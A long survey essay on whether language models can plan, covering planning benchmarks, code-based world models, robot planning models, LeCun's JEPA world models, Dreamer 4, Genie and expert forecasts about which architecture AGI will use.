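Kambhampati argues that language models can't plan, and that their plans come without a guarantee of correctness unless something checks them. Better models can prove the first claim wrong, but the second holds however often unchecked plans turn out to be right.

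### Planning benchmarks from 2023 to 2026

Early results supported both parts. In a 2022 test by Valmeekam, Kambhampati and colleagues, GPT-3 solved about 1% of Blocksworld problems, compared with 78% for people. Their later benchmark, PlanBench (2023), includes Blocksworld problems with at most five blocks and solutions of at most 16 moves. Disguising the names of the actions and objects made language models' scores fall sharply. Such changes don't affect a conventional planner, because it uses only the structure of the problem.

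Results were very different by 2025. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp tested language models on 360 new tasks from eight domains of an international planning competition in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025). They first published the study as *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models* and later added newer models. Some Blocksworld tasks had as many as 477 blocks. Each model received the PDDL files and had one attempt without tools, and a separate program checked every plan. The conventional planners had 30 minutes per task.

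| System | Tasks solved, ordinary names | Tasks solved, random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| LAMA (conventional) | 204 | 204 |
| DecStar (conventional) | 227 | 227 |
| Scorpion Maidu (conventional) | 234 | 234 |

The planners DecStar and Scorpion Maidu each won a track of the 2023 planning competition. Gemini 3.1 Pro beat both when the problems used ordinary names, and nearly matched Scorpion Maidu when the names were random. Some correct plans had hundreds of steps, and one of GPT-5's had 1,729.

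Gemini's lead over Scorpion Maidu varies a lot by domain. It solved 44 of 45 tasks about making sandwiches for children with allergies, compared with Scorpion Maidu's 23. It trailed on tasks about coordinating planetary rovers, solving 16 to Scorpion Maidu's 31.

The results with random names are hard to explain by familiar words alone. Gemini 3.1 Pro recognized four of the eight domains from their structure, so it may have drawn on what it had read about them. But in the other four, it lost only seven of the 141 tasks it had solved with ordinary names. *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (2026) interprets the drops with disguised names as confirmation that progress comes from knowledge of the world rather than symbolic search. That conclusion seems too strong when a model still solves 231 tasks with the names disguised.

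Names still matter for some models. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (2026), Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi gradually replaced the terms that describe a Blocksworld situation and left the problems otherwise unchanged. The share of valid plans fell from 67.5% to 40.0%. The model they tested always attempted a plan, but its plans contained more malformed and impossible actions.

The most recent test of leading models uses sliding puzzles, in which numbered tiles move around a 4 × 4 board with one empty cell. In *Verifiable Efficiency Limits of Innate LLM Planning in Sliding Puzzles* (2026), Cheng and Ling asked each model for the shortest complete solution in one response, without tools. Their main set has 320 boards with shortest solutions of 10 to 40 moves, and each model attempted each board three times.

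| Model | Solved | Solved in the fewest moves | Average extra moves when solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 26.7% | 8.3 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 100% | 24.0% | 9.7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 100% | 10.1% | 13.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 84.2% | 0% | 30.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.5% | 0% | 28.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 60.0% | 0% | 19.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.0% | 0.8% | 19.8 |

Astra wastes more moves when the shortest solution is longer. When 40 moves were enough, it typically used a little over 60. On 80 harder boards that needed 50 or 60 moves, the top three models still solved every board, but Astra averaged 71 extra moves. The boards were also favorable, since each had a shortest solution in which every move brings a tile closer to its place, while many sliding puzzles require moving a tile away first.

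The leading language models are now excellent at finding a valid plan but poor at finding the shortest one. Corrêa and colleagues also tested only whether plans were valid, and they note that conventional planners keep a decisive advantage when the plan has to be optimal.

Acting on a plan brings further problems. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues gave four models 50 tasks in ordinary language, ten of them impossible. The best setup solved 78% of the possible tasks when it only had to write a plan, but at most 40% when an agent had to carry out its actions one by one. This drop is surprising because an agent can request the full description, write the whole plan, then execute it. Instead, the agents mostly acted without checking the current state, and a single illegal action ended the attempt. They recognized an impossible task less than 10% of the time. The models include Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite,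 so the scores are weak evidence of what Astra could do, but most benchmarks never test whether a model can report that no plan exists.

### World models written as code

A planner that uses a language model to predict each state has to run the model again for every possibility in its search. The model can instead write the rules of the environment as a program, which then makes thousands of predictions with almost no compute.

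Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues at Google DeepMind used this method to play ten two-player games, four of them invented for the study (*Code World Models for General Game Playing*, 2025). For each game, Gemini 2.5 Pro received the written rules and records of five matches. It wrote Python functions that list the legal moves, update the state, assign rewards and detect the end of the game. A program tested the code against the records, for example by checking that a recorded move led to the recorded position, and sent any errors back for the model to fix. Once the code passed or the budget for revisions ran out, Monte Carlo tree search used the code to choose moves, with 1,000 simulations per move.

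In games with hidden information, the player also has to guess what it can't see, so Gemini wrote another function that produces possible histories of the game, including the hidden cards, that fit what the player has observed.

The resulting player beat Gemini 2.5 Pro, which chose its moves directly, in all five games where everything is visible. It played about as well as a player that searched with the true rules. It also beat or matched Gemini in four of the five games with hidden information. In gin rummy, the code still got more than a fifth of test transitions wrong after 500 calls to the language model, probably because the scoring has many interacting steps. The player still beat Gemini at gin rummy, but Gemini played the game very badly.

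The comparison shows that the same language model can be more useful for writing a simulator than for playing the game directly. However, the comparison doesn't equalize compute, and the opponent is now an old model.

A simulator can pass its tests and still contain errors that make a planner play worse. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) studies a small war game with a tiebreak rule based on the pieces left at the move limit. The rule decides about 2.5% of games between random players but roughly half of those between competent ones. Code that left out this rule matched every sampled transition and was right about more than 98% of the states that the planner visited. However, the planner using this code scored 0.404 against a player with the true rules, compared with 0.495 for an evenly matched player.

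The expected harm from a rule that the tests miss is

danger = play cost × (1 − r)ᴺ

where r is the chance that a random game triggers the rule and N is the number of games in the test. The play cost here is 0.091, the difference between the two scores. With r = 0.025, ten test games leave an expected cost of about 0.071, and a hundred reduce it to 0.007.

Models from the GPT-5 family encoded the rules they were given but didn't infer the omitted one, even when given more data, including examples chosen to show it. Completing the rules and testing on the kind of game a good player would play worked better. In another game, built to expose the problem, a faulty function passed 8,156 checks but lost every game. Replacing one of the 2,000 random test games with a game played by a trusted planner exposed the fault.

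The taxi model has a similar weakness, but here the planner's own skill leads it to the situations where the simulator is wrong. A programmer can at least read code and add the missing rule.

### A language model that directs a robot

Google DeepMind's robots use one model to plan and another to move the body. New versions of both came out in July 2026. The planning model, Gemini Robotics ER 2, takes in video, sound and text. According to Parada's *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (2026), it observes the room, works out the steps of a task, passes them to the action model and tracks progress until the task is done. The action model, Gemini Robotics 2, is a vision-language-action model.

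The instructions can be fairly broad. One was to put a watering can into a green bin on the bottom shelf. The action model made a humanoid robot walk to a table, pick up the can, take a few steps to the shelves and put the can in the bin. The planning model combines such actions into tasks that last several minutes and involve hundreds of decisions.

Developers can connect the planning model to other action models or navigation programs by listing them as tools. Hansen and Xu, in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), describe a demonstration in which the model directs Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot Spot to fetch a snack. The model can plan the next step while the robot is still moving, which avoids long pauses.

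The model has difficulty telling when a step is finished. It places video frames in the correct one of five bands, from 0–20% complete to 80–100% complete, 57.4% of the time. It is much better at finding the moment when something important happens, such as when to stop pouring coffee. Its accuracy on that task is 91.3%, with an average error of 0.96 seconds, which could still be enough to overfill a cup.

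Even with newer models, there is still reason to divide the work between a planning model and an action model. *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) cites an evaluation in which GPT-6 Astra both chose a robot's actions directly and worked with a pretrained action model. Precise and fast-changing movements remained difficult. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* presents a later action model that can control robots ranging from tabletop arms to full humanoids, but it still carries out the movements and doesn't replace the planning model.

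These robots plan mostly through the language model's reasoning. The announcements don't describe a separate program that searches through alternative plans, such as the one RAP uses.

### Whether reasoning models still need external search

Through reinforcement learning, a model rewarded for reaching a solution can learn when to try an alternative or go back. *Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies this theoretically, for a transformer that must explore a hidden tree by interacting with it. Developers can also train a model on examples of search. *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes Searchformer, which learned to imitate a classic search algorithm on Sokoban, a box-pushing game, and then to solve the puzzles in fewer search steps.

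Written reasoning seems to contain useful search. *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (2026) reconstructs the moves that models consider while playing a game. Models that searched more won more often. GPT-OSS-120B also built larger trees and won more games at high reasoning effort than at medium. The paper treats this as evidence that search causes wins, but high effort also gives the model more tokens for everything else, such as checking its moves.

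Adding a search procedure around a model now often improves planning only a little. Huang, Zhang and colleagues, in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026), gave open models files for recording states still to explore, states already visited, and dead ends. For seven of the eight models that could use this setup, overall accuracy was no higher than with ordinary chain of thought. Longer reasoning mainly helped with questions about whether an action was possible and what it would do. It helped little with questions about whether a situation could ever be reached, which depend on the whole space of possibilities. These models had at most 27 billion parameters, so larger ones may do better.

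Few studies compare the arrangements at roughly equal compute. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues come closest, by counting tokens. Tree of Thoughts, a method that has the model propose and rate several branches of reasoning, used about ten times as many tokens as simply asking for a plan. Other methods succeeded at least as often with fewer tokens. Ordinary chain of thought raised the success rate by up to 20 percentage points for three of the four models, but no gain from any prompting method was statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. Success rates varied more between models than between methods.

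A proper test would give one strong reasoning model a fixed amount of compute and compare spending it on a longer chain of thought with spending it on external search. None of these studies did this. In the studies of code world models, the search is conventional code that takes little compute. When Aguilar Martín repeated the method with Connect Four, the searching player won 29 games to 1 against the language model that had written its simulator. All the language model calls in that project cost about $2. The result is strong evidence for external search in games with clear rules, at least against a model playing directly without much deliberation.

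Conventional planners also need much less hardware, which favors them when a problem is already written in PDDL. In tests by Corrêa and colleagues, the planners ran on one processor core and typically finished within seconds, while DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 GiB of GPU memory. A company might therefore send easy or loosely described tasks to a language model and hard formal ones to a planner. Debnath and colleagues found that a decades-old formula predicts the length of the shortest plan very well without solving the task, but that knowing which tasks a particular language model tends to fail was more important for choosing between the model and a planner.

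Search can also help during training, even if the finished system doesn't use it. *DeepSearch* (2025) used tree search to find better solutions for a 1.5-billion-parameter model to learn from. The model averaged 62.95% on math benchmarks, a record for its size at the time, with 5.7 times fewer GPU hours.

External search is therefore no longer necessary in many formal tasks for finding a valid plan, the main purpose of systems like RAP. It is still valuable when the plan must be the shortest possible, when the rules are exact and simulation takes little compute, or when the system must prove that no plan exists. The transformer would remain one component of a system that kept a separate search program, but if the model does its own searching, the same network is both the planner and the language model.

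The case for an external checker has held up better than the case for external search. Cheng and Ling's program detected an illegal move in 1.7% of the plans from even GPT-5.6 Sol, which solved most of the puzzles. Checking a plan only requires simulating it once, which takes a tiny fraction of the computation needed to find it. That advantage is smaller in the physical world, because nobody has a complete set of rules for a kitchen, and a checker would need its own model of what happens when a robot reaches for a cup.

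## World models learned from video and action

A robot reaching for a cup needs to make predictions that nobody has written down as rules. A network can learn to make them by training on video, and Yann LeCun argues that human-level AI will have to learn mainly from video rather than text. LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning and worked at Meta for about 12 years, eventually as chief AI scientist. He left in late 2025 and now chairs Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs, which Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) describes as a $1.03 billion bet against large language models. According to *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026), he still considered these models a dead end in July 2026.

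### What text leaves out

One of LeCun's arguments compares amounts of data. In Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, from 2024, he puts a large language model's training text at about 10¹³ tokens, or 2 × 10¹³ bytes. Reading it all would take a person 170,000 years at eight hours a day. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and LeCun estimates that the optic nerve carries 20 megabytes per second:

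16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 × 10⁷ bytes ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁵ bytes

The child has therefore received more than 50 times as much data through vision alone. LeCun adds that people rarely write down what everyone knows from experience, so more text wouldn't close the gap. You can imagine how a water bottle would look after a quarter turn without words.

Bytes are a poor measure of what a learner can use, though. Fridman objected that language is already highly compressed, while what we see changes little from one moment to the next. Meta's V-JEPA 2 trained on over a million hours of video, more than 60 times the hours a four-year-old has been awake, though at low resolution. It still had trouble picking up a box, so the amount of visual data can't fully explain the difference between a child and a machine.

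The argument also applies less well to models that take in images, video and sound, as Gemini Robotics ER 2 does. In 2024, LeCun called the vision extensions of language models "hacks" that didn't give them intuitive physics. He also said that language models "certainly can't plan", but planning results from 2025 and 2026 have made that claim outdated, at least for formal tasks.

### Whether errors compound

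LeCun's other well-known argument is about generating one token at a time. Let e be the probability that any given token takes the answer off course, and n the number of tokens. If the errors are independent and the model never recovers from one, the probability that the whole answer is correct is

(1 − e)ⁿ

When e = 0.01, this probability is about 0.37 for n = 100 and about 0.00004 for n = 1,000. Miranda (2026) calculates in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* that the probability halves about every 70 tokens when e is 1%, and every 700 when e is 0.1%. LeCun concludes, in posts reproduced on the Japanese page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*, that training can reduce e but can't eliminate the problem, and that to solve it, models have to stop generating text autoregressively.

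The algebra is right, so the dispute is over the assumptions. Miranda lists three: e is the same at every position, errors are independent, and no error can be repaired. LeCun himself called independence "a very strong assumption" on the podcast.

Dropping the third assumption changes the result. Suppose a model goes off course with probability 0.01 at each step but, once off course, notices and recovers with probability 0.2 at each step. As the text gets longer, the probability that the model is on course levels off at 0.2/(0.2 + 0.01), or about 95%. A proof checker, a failed software test, or the model's rereading of its own chain of thought can prompt such a recovery. The text still contains mistakes, but the final answer may be right.

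*Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) instead drops the assumption that e is constant. It separates k key tokens, where the model makes a real decision, from the rest, which are nearly certain:

P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)ᵏ · (1 − e_non)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

A 1,000-token answer is right about 74% of the time if 20 of its tokens are key ones with an error rate of 1% and the others have an error rate of 0.01%. The chance of getting all the other tokens right still shrinks exponentially with length if their error rate stays fixed. But the paper argues that this rate usually falls as the context grows, and that the number of key tokens grows more slowly than the total.

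A LessWrong reply, *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"*, attributes the problem to the training data. Books contain few examples of a writer making a mistake and then correcting it, so a model that imitates books has little chance to learn how. According to the reply, a dataset of such corrections is unlikely ever to exist, because it would have to be many times bigger than the internet. Reinforcement learning has since provided a way around this by training a model on its own attempts, including those in which it made a mistake and recovered.

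Recent results on long tasks don't fit the simple formula if the error rate is anywhere near 1%. GPT-6 Astra solved all 80 of the harder sliding puzzles in Cheng and Ling's 2026 test without tools, and its solutions averaged at least 121 moves. With a 1% error rate per move, the chance of completing one solution of that length would be about 30%. To have an even chance of completing all 80, Astra would need an error rate below roughly 1 in 14,000 moves. The test can't show whether Astra rarely makes mistakes or corrects them while reasoning, but in either case the argument has no practical force at this length.

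Weaker models can do even worse than LeCun predicts. In the experiments by He and colleagues, Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell from 62% for 4 rotations to 29% for 8. LeCun's formula, which assumes a constant error rate, would have given 38%.

### Predicting encodings instead of pixels

LeCun has a different objection to current video models. When a camera pans across a room, a model might predict that a wall and a couch will come into view, but it can't predict the texture of the carpet. LeCun explains in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026) that a language model can give a probability to every possible token, but nobody knows how to do the same for every possible video frame.

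His solution is to predict only an abstract representation of what comes next. He compares it to the ideal gas law, which relates a gas's pressure to its temperature without tracking individual molecules. A joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) learns such a representation with two networks. An encoder turns part of a video into vectors, and a predictor uses them to predict the encoding of another part, such as a later frame. The loss compares the prediction with the actual encoding rather than with pixels, so the encoder can leave out the carpet's texture.

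Training fails if the encoder outputs the same vectors for every video, because the predictor can then always be right without learning anything. Researchers call this collapse, and much of the work on JEPAs goes into preventing it.

To plan, the system also needs a predictor that takes an action as input. The system encodes the present and an image of the goal, predicts the encoding that each possible action would lead to, and picks the action whose prediction is nearest the goal. Suppose the goal's encoding is (3, 1), and three actions lead to predicted encodings of (2, 1), (0, 2) and (3, −2). Adding up how far apart the corresponding numbers are gives distances of 1, 4 and 3, so the robot takes the first action.

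### V-JEPA 2 and the robot arms

*V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025), a project LeCun worked on at Meta, tested this method on real robots. The researchers first hid parts of internet videos and trained a model to predict the encodings of the hidden parts. To prevent collapse, they produced the targets with a second encoder, whose weights were a slowly updated average of the main encoder's. The main encoder has up to a billion parameters.

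The researchers then froze the encoder and trained a new predictor with about 300 million parameters on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm. Each action is seven numbers that describe how the gripper moves, turns and opens or closes. To choose an action, a program sampled 800 candidates, kept the best and sampled again around them, for ten rounds. The robot carried out the chosen action, and the program planned again from a new camera image.

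Assran and colleagues used the system on robot arms in two labs that didn't appear in the training data. The table compares it with Octo, a vision-language-action model trained to imitate more than a million robot recordings and then trained further on the same collection of arm videos. Each figure is the average of ten trials in each lab.

| Task | V-JEPA 2 with planning | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
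| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 65% | 10% |

Picking up and placing an object succeeded more often than grasping alone, even though it includes grasping. With only 20 trials per task, the table shows the gap between the two systems more reliably than the difficulty of each task.

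The second comparison bears more directly on LeCun's argument. Cosmos, a video generation model, also predicted the result of each action, but took four minutes to choose one, compared with 16 seconds for V-JEPA 2. In the one lab where Assran and colleagues compared the two, Cosmos never succeeded at picking up and placing an object, while V-JEPA 2 did so in 80% of trials with the cup and 50% with the box. Cosmos was so slow that it could evaluate only 80 candidate actions per round, so the result shows that predicting encodings is much faster than generating video, but not that the predictions are more accurate.

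People also did some of the planning. For the pick-and-place tasks, they gave the robot images of two intermediate stages as well as the final goal, and a fixed schedule for switching between them. They tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked well.

Errors also compound in V-JEPA 2. It predicts distant frames by feeding its predictions back in, and Assran and colleagues report that these get less accurate with each step. Planning again after every action limits the error because the robot can compare its situation with a real image. A language model corrects itself in much the same way when it runs a test after each change to its code.

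### Newer JEPA results

AMI Labs and its competitors keep much of their work secret, according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026). The recent public evidence comes from research papers, including some by LeCun's collaborators outside the company.

*LeWAM* (Balestriero, 2026) is a JEPA that trains the encoder, the predictor and the choice of actions together instead of in stages. To prevent collapse, it pushes the encodings toward a bell-shaped distribution that spreads equally in all directions. Compared with earlier JEPAs, it raised success from 28.6% to 89.7% on tasks that involve contact with objects and from 10.9% to 46.2% on long tasks, and it planned 32 times faster. When trained by imitation, it was only competitive with established methods.

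LeCun and coworkers at New York University have also worked on robots that encounter unexpected conditions, such as an unusually light object. *Ying Wang introduces world model that keeps learning after training* (NYU CDS, 2026) describes a world model that responds to these conditions while it plans.

The advantage of predictable encodings may depend on whether the material is familiar. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) compared two video encoders for a world model, one trained only to reconstruct frames and one also trained to make its compressed frames predictable. The second led to better predictions on unfamiliar material with both a small and a larger world model. On familiar material, the effect was mixed for the small model and negative for the larger one. Each comparison used a single training run, but the results give some reason to doubt that the benefit will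 grow with scale.

### Dreamer 4 and training in imagination

Dreamer 4, from Google DeepMind, learns to act inside its own world model. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) gave it the task of getting a diamond in the video game Minecraft. The task takes an experienced player about 20 minutes, or 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions, and requires collecting materials and making a series of tools first.

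*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) reports that an earlier version of Dreamer found diamonds in Minecraft by playing the game for 100 million steps. Dreamer 4 couldn't play during training and learned only from 2,541 hours of recordings of people playing. This is closer to the situation of a robot, which could break things if it learned by trial and error.

Training had three stages. In the first, a 400-million-parameter network learned to compress video frames, and a 1.6-billion-parameter network learned to predict the next compressed frame from earlier frames and actions. In the second, the model also learned to predict the players' actions and the rewards for completing tasks such as making a pickaxe. In the third, it generated imaginary play, and reinforcement learning made it more likely to choose actions that led to high predicted rewards.

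In 1,000 hour-long games, Dreamer 4 made a stone pickaxe more than 90% of the time and an iron one 29% of the time. It got a diamond in 0.7% of games, which no earlier agent had done by learning from recordings alone. An agent built on Gemma 3, a vision-language model with far more pretraining, learned to imitate the same recordings and made the iron pickaxe in 11% of games. Training in imagination helped Dreamer 4 most with the hardest steps. As with V-JEPA 2, people supplied the overall plan, in this case as a fixed sequence of prompts specifying which item to get next.

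Hafner and colleagues also had a person try 16 tasks inside Dreamer 4's world model, such as building a wall or riding a boat. The person completed 14, compared with 5 in the best earlier Minecraft model, which filled the scene with structures nobody had built. But Dreamer 4 can use only the last 9.6 seconds, and items in the player's inventory sometimes changed.

Video with action labels is scarce compared with ordinary video, but Dreamer 4 needed little of it. When Hafner and colleagues removed the labels from all but 100 hours of the recordings, the model predicted the results of actions 85% or 100% as well as it did with all the labels, depending on the measure of image quality.

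These results weaken LeCun's case against reconstruction. Dreamer 4 compresses frames with a network trained to reproduce pixels, a method that LeCun called a failure in 2024. Yet what Dreamer 4 learned was more useful for choosing actions than what Gemma 3 learned in pretraining. But Minecraft is made of blocks and follows fixed rules, so it has much less of the unpredictable detail that concerns LeCun than the real world does.

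### Genie's generated worlds

Google DeepMind's Genie models generate worlds that a person or an agent can move through. Google DeepMind (2024) presented Genie 2 as a potentially limitless source of new environments for training agents. Genie 3, which followed in August 2025, creates a world from a text prompt and generates each frame from the user's actions and up to a minute of earlier frames. According to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's Genie 3 creates interactive 3D worlds*, it runs at 24 frames per second and its worlds stay consistent for several minutes.

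In January 2026, Google opened a Genie prototype to some paying subscribers in the United States (Rivas, Breece and Chambers, 2026, *Project Genie*). Google later added real locations from Street View. According to heise online's *Like 2021 with LLMs*, the researchers are more interested in training robots and simulating disasters than in games.

A world model can produce realistic video and still be a poor place to train an agent. Hafner and colleagues write that models such as Genie 3 cover far more varied scenes than Dreamer but still have trouble with the exact physics of objects. They couldn't compare Genie 3 and Dreamer directly, because Genie 3 accepted only camera movements and one general "interact" button. A robot trained in a model with inaccurate physics might learn to exploit the model's errors, just as a planner can exploit a missing rule in a simulator written as code.

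### Three different things to replace

LeCun wants to replace language models as the main route to human-level AI and next-token prediction as the way to train models, but neither change requires replacing the transformer.

| System | What it predicts | Which parts are transformers |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2 | Encodings of hidden parts of a video, or of the next frame after an action | The encoder and both predictors, but not the program that searches for actions |
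| Dreamer 4 | Compressed video frames, actions and rewards | The frame compressor and the world model, but not the small networks that output actions and rewards |
| Genie 3 | The next video frame | Probably the main network, since Hafner and colleagues name diffusion transformers as a typical basis for such models |

V-JEPA 2's encoder is a Vision Transformer. In 2024, LeCun said that learning by reconstruction had failed for images because of the training, and that "the architecture of the encoder is good." The three changes are independent of one another. For example, a language model made only of Mamba layers predicts the next token without a transformer, while a text diffusion model such as LLaDA uses a transformer without next-token prediction.

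Even the line between next-token prediction and JEPA is less sharp than the debate suggests. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) points out that a language model also encodes a context c as a vector h(c) and compares it with a learned vector w for each possible next token y. After ideal training,

h(c) · w_y = log p(y | c) + b(c)

where b(c) is the same for every token. In this view, next-token prediction is a JEPA that predicts the continuation of a text from its beginning. The paper's complaint is that the two parts share an author's wording and style, so the model spends part of its capacity on those instead of on the world. Two differently worded descriptions of the same kitchen would presumably be a better pair. LeCun and Balestriero claim a large advantage for good training data of this general kind. In a study they posted in October 2026,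 a small model formed a better picture of the world than a language model 660 times its size, according to Cadot (2026), in *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve*.

The two approaches can also be combined. Assran and colleagues connected V-JEPA 2's encoder to a language model, and the resulting system scored higher than any earlier model of about 8 billion parameters on several video question-answering tests. A language model could also supply the intermediate goals that people gave to V-JEPA 2 and Dreamer 4.

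If the first AGI used a JEPA built like V-JEPA 2 for most of its thinking, LeCun would be right about language models and the transformer would still survive in the strict sense. But a JEPA can use any kind of network as its encoder, so an AGI built on one might not contain a transformer. So far, world models have moved toward transformers. Dreamer 3's world model was a recurrent network, and Hafner and colleagues replaced it with a transformer because the older design couldn't fit complex real-world data.

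## What researchers and forecasters expect

In November 2016, seven months before the transformer paper appeared, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that people might build AGI without learning anything fundamentally new about how intelligence works. In this scenario, which he called "prosaic" AGI, developers would scale up known methods such as reinforcement learning to build a system that matches human behavior. Christiano put the chance of this at more than 10%, and thought it was much higher if AGI came within 10 to 20 years.

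The transformer was a new architecture, but it mostly combined known parts, and its successor could too. AGI could therefore need a new architecture without needing a new idea about intelligence. People who predict "breakthroughs" often don't say which of the two they mean.

### Why safety researchers care about the architecture

Christiano thought safety research could start before anyone knew how AGI would work, because the proposals of the time hardly depended on details such as the architecture. He also argued that knowing the answer in advance would speed up the work by a factor of at most 1/p, where p is the probability of the most likely possibility. Suppose there are three candidate architectures, with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. Researchers who work only on the first have a 50% chance that their work will apply, so knowing the right architecture in advance would at most double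 the expected value of their work.

Some safety methods depend on the architecture. Ablating an attention head requires a network that has attention heads, and monitoring a chain of thought requires a model that reasons in text. Other methods work on the vectors that pass from layer to layer, which recurrent models also have. In *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) tried several of these methods on Mamba and RWKV, two recurrent designs. One was steering, which adds a vector to the model's internal vectors to make some behavior more likely. Steering worked, though somewhat less strongly than in transformers. The largest change in the probability of a behavior was 0.15 for a Mamba model and 0.2 for a transformer of similar size.

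Recurrent models also carry a state from token to token, and tools made for transformers don't look there. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, measured how much such tools miss. They used the Jacobian lens, which estimates what words an internal vector h disposes the model to produce. The lens averages, over many texts and positions, how much a small change in h would change the model's final vectors:

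J = average of ∂Z/∂h

Here Z is the sum of the last layer's vectors at the current and later positions. Multiplying h by J converts it to the format of those final vectors, and the model's output matrix then ranks the words in the vocabulary. Wang and Reid fitted one lens to the ordinary vectors and another to the recurrent state in four Mamba models with 1.5 to 2.8 billion parameters.

Given a prompt about what lies north of the state that contains the Space Needle, Mamba-2 correctly answers Canada. Both lenses detect "Seattle" as soon as the model has processed "Needle", although the prompt never mentions the city. As the model processes "its northern border", "Seattle" drops out of the top 100 words in every layer's ordinary vectors, but it stays first in one layer's state until the end of the prompt.

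Wang and Reid also scored the lenses from 0 to 1 on how highly they ranked known intermediate concepts in six kinds of task. For Mamba-2, the state lens beat the ordinary one on all six. It scored 0.795 against 0.460 on order of operations in arithmetic, and 0.706 against 0.303 on correcting typos, but still only 0.101 on poetry.

Changing a model's reasoning was much harder than reading it. Wang and Reid replaced an intermediate concept, such as Brazil, with another, such as Mexico, and checked whether the model then gave Spanish as the language. The five models gave the answer that matched the new concept in only 5 to 15 of 90 trials. A different edit put the new concept among Mamba-2's five most likely next words in 333 of 335 trials, up from 114. But on two-step questions, models edited this way often output the new concept itself, like answering "Mexico" when asked for a language.

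Recurrence may not be the cause of this, because Pythia, a transformer of similar size, had the lowest score, 5 of 90. The small models also often got the questions wrong before any editing, when Pythia answered 19 of the 90 correctly and Mamba-2 answered 25.

Other comparisons disagree about how much will carry over. *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (2026) found that nearly all the features in a Mamba model had a counterpart in Pythia, but the researchers extracted more features from Pythia, which made a match easier to find. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) found that different language models represent their input similarly, scoring 0.875 out of 1, but that the score drops to 0.274 in the late layers, after the model has settled on an answer. The paper concludes that findings about late-stage reasoning are unlikely to transfer.

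It also gives an example of a problem within the transformer family. Intervening on a single head changed up to 43–63% of answers in models with ordinary multi-head attention, but at most 20% in models with grouped-query attention, where heads share keys and values. Nearly everyone would call both kinds of model transformers, so a finding about heads may not hold even from one transformer to another.

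### Where the best-known researchers stand

Asked in early 2026 which undervalued field might suddenly take off, Sam Altman bet that there was another architecture to find, with as big a gain over transformers as transformers had over LSTMs. He added that AI models were finally smart enough to help find it. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, presents the remark as a concession that scaling won't lead to AGI (*Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*).

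Altman's other statements don't fit that reading. In February 2026, he told students at Stanford that current sophomores would graduate into a world with AGI, according to The Stanford Daily's *Sam Altman projects AGI development, AI integration at TreeHacks* (2026). Those students would graduate around 2028. He can believe that a much better architecture exists without believing that AGI requires it.

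Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI's Next Breakthroughs* (Kantrowitz, 2026) that AGI would probably take one or two more big breakthroughs and was five to ten years away. His candidates were continual learning, better memory, more efficient use of the context, and long-term planning. He sets a high standard for AGI. The system would have to be capable of something like Einstein's discovery of general relativity, and it would need physical skill too.

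Hassabis was nevertheless sure that large foundation models, meaning general-purpose models such as Gemini, would be a key component of AGI, and he rejected LeCun's view that they are a dead end. He questioned only whether AGI would need other components too. If foundation models remain transformers, his prediction implies that the transformer will be part of AGI. He didn't promise that they would remain transformers, and he mentioned that his researchers were also looking for new architectures.

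Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, was more definite about text models. In an interview months before Astra came out, he said the debate over how far they could go was settled and that "it is going to go to AGI" (Kantrowitz, in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*). He was explaining why OpenAI had given up its video generator, Sora, which he called a different branch of the technology. When the interviewer asked whether OpenAI might miss something by concentrating on text models, he answered "absolutely, yes". Brockman is betting on one family of models, and OpenAI could change most of the layers in those models while staying within that family.

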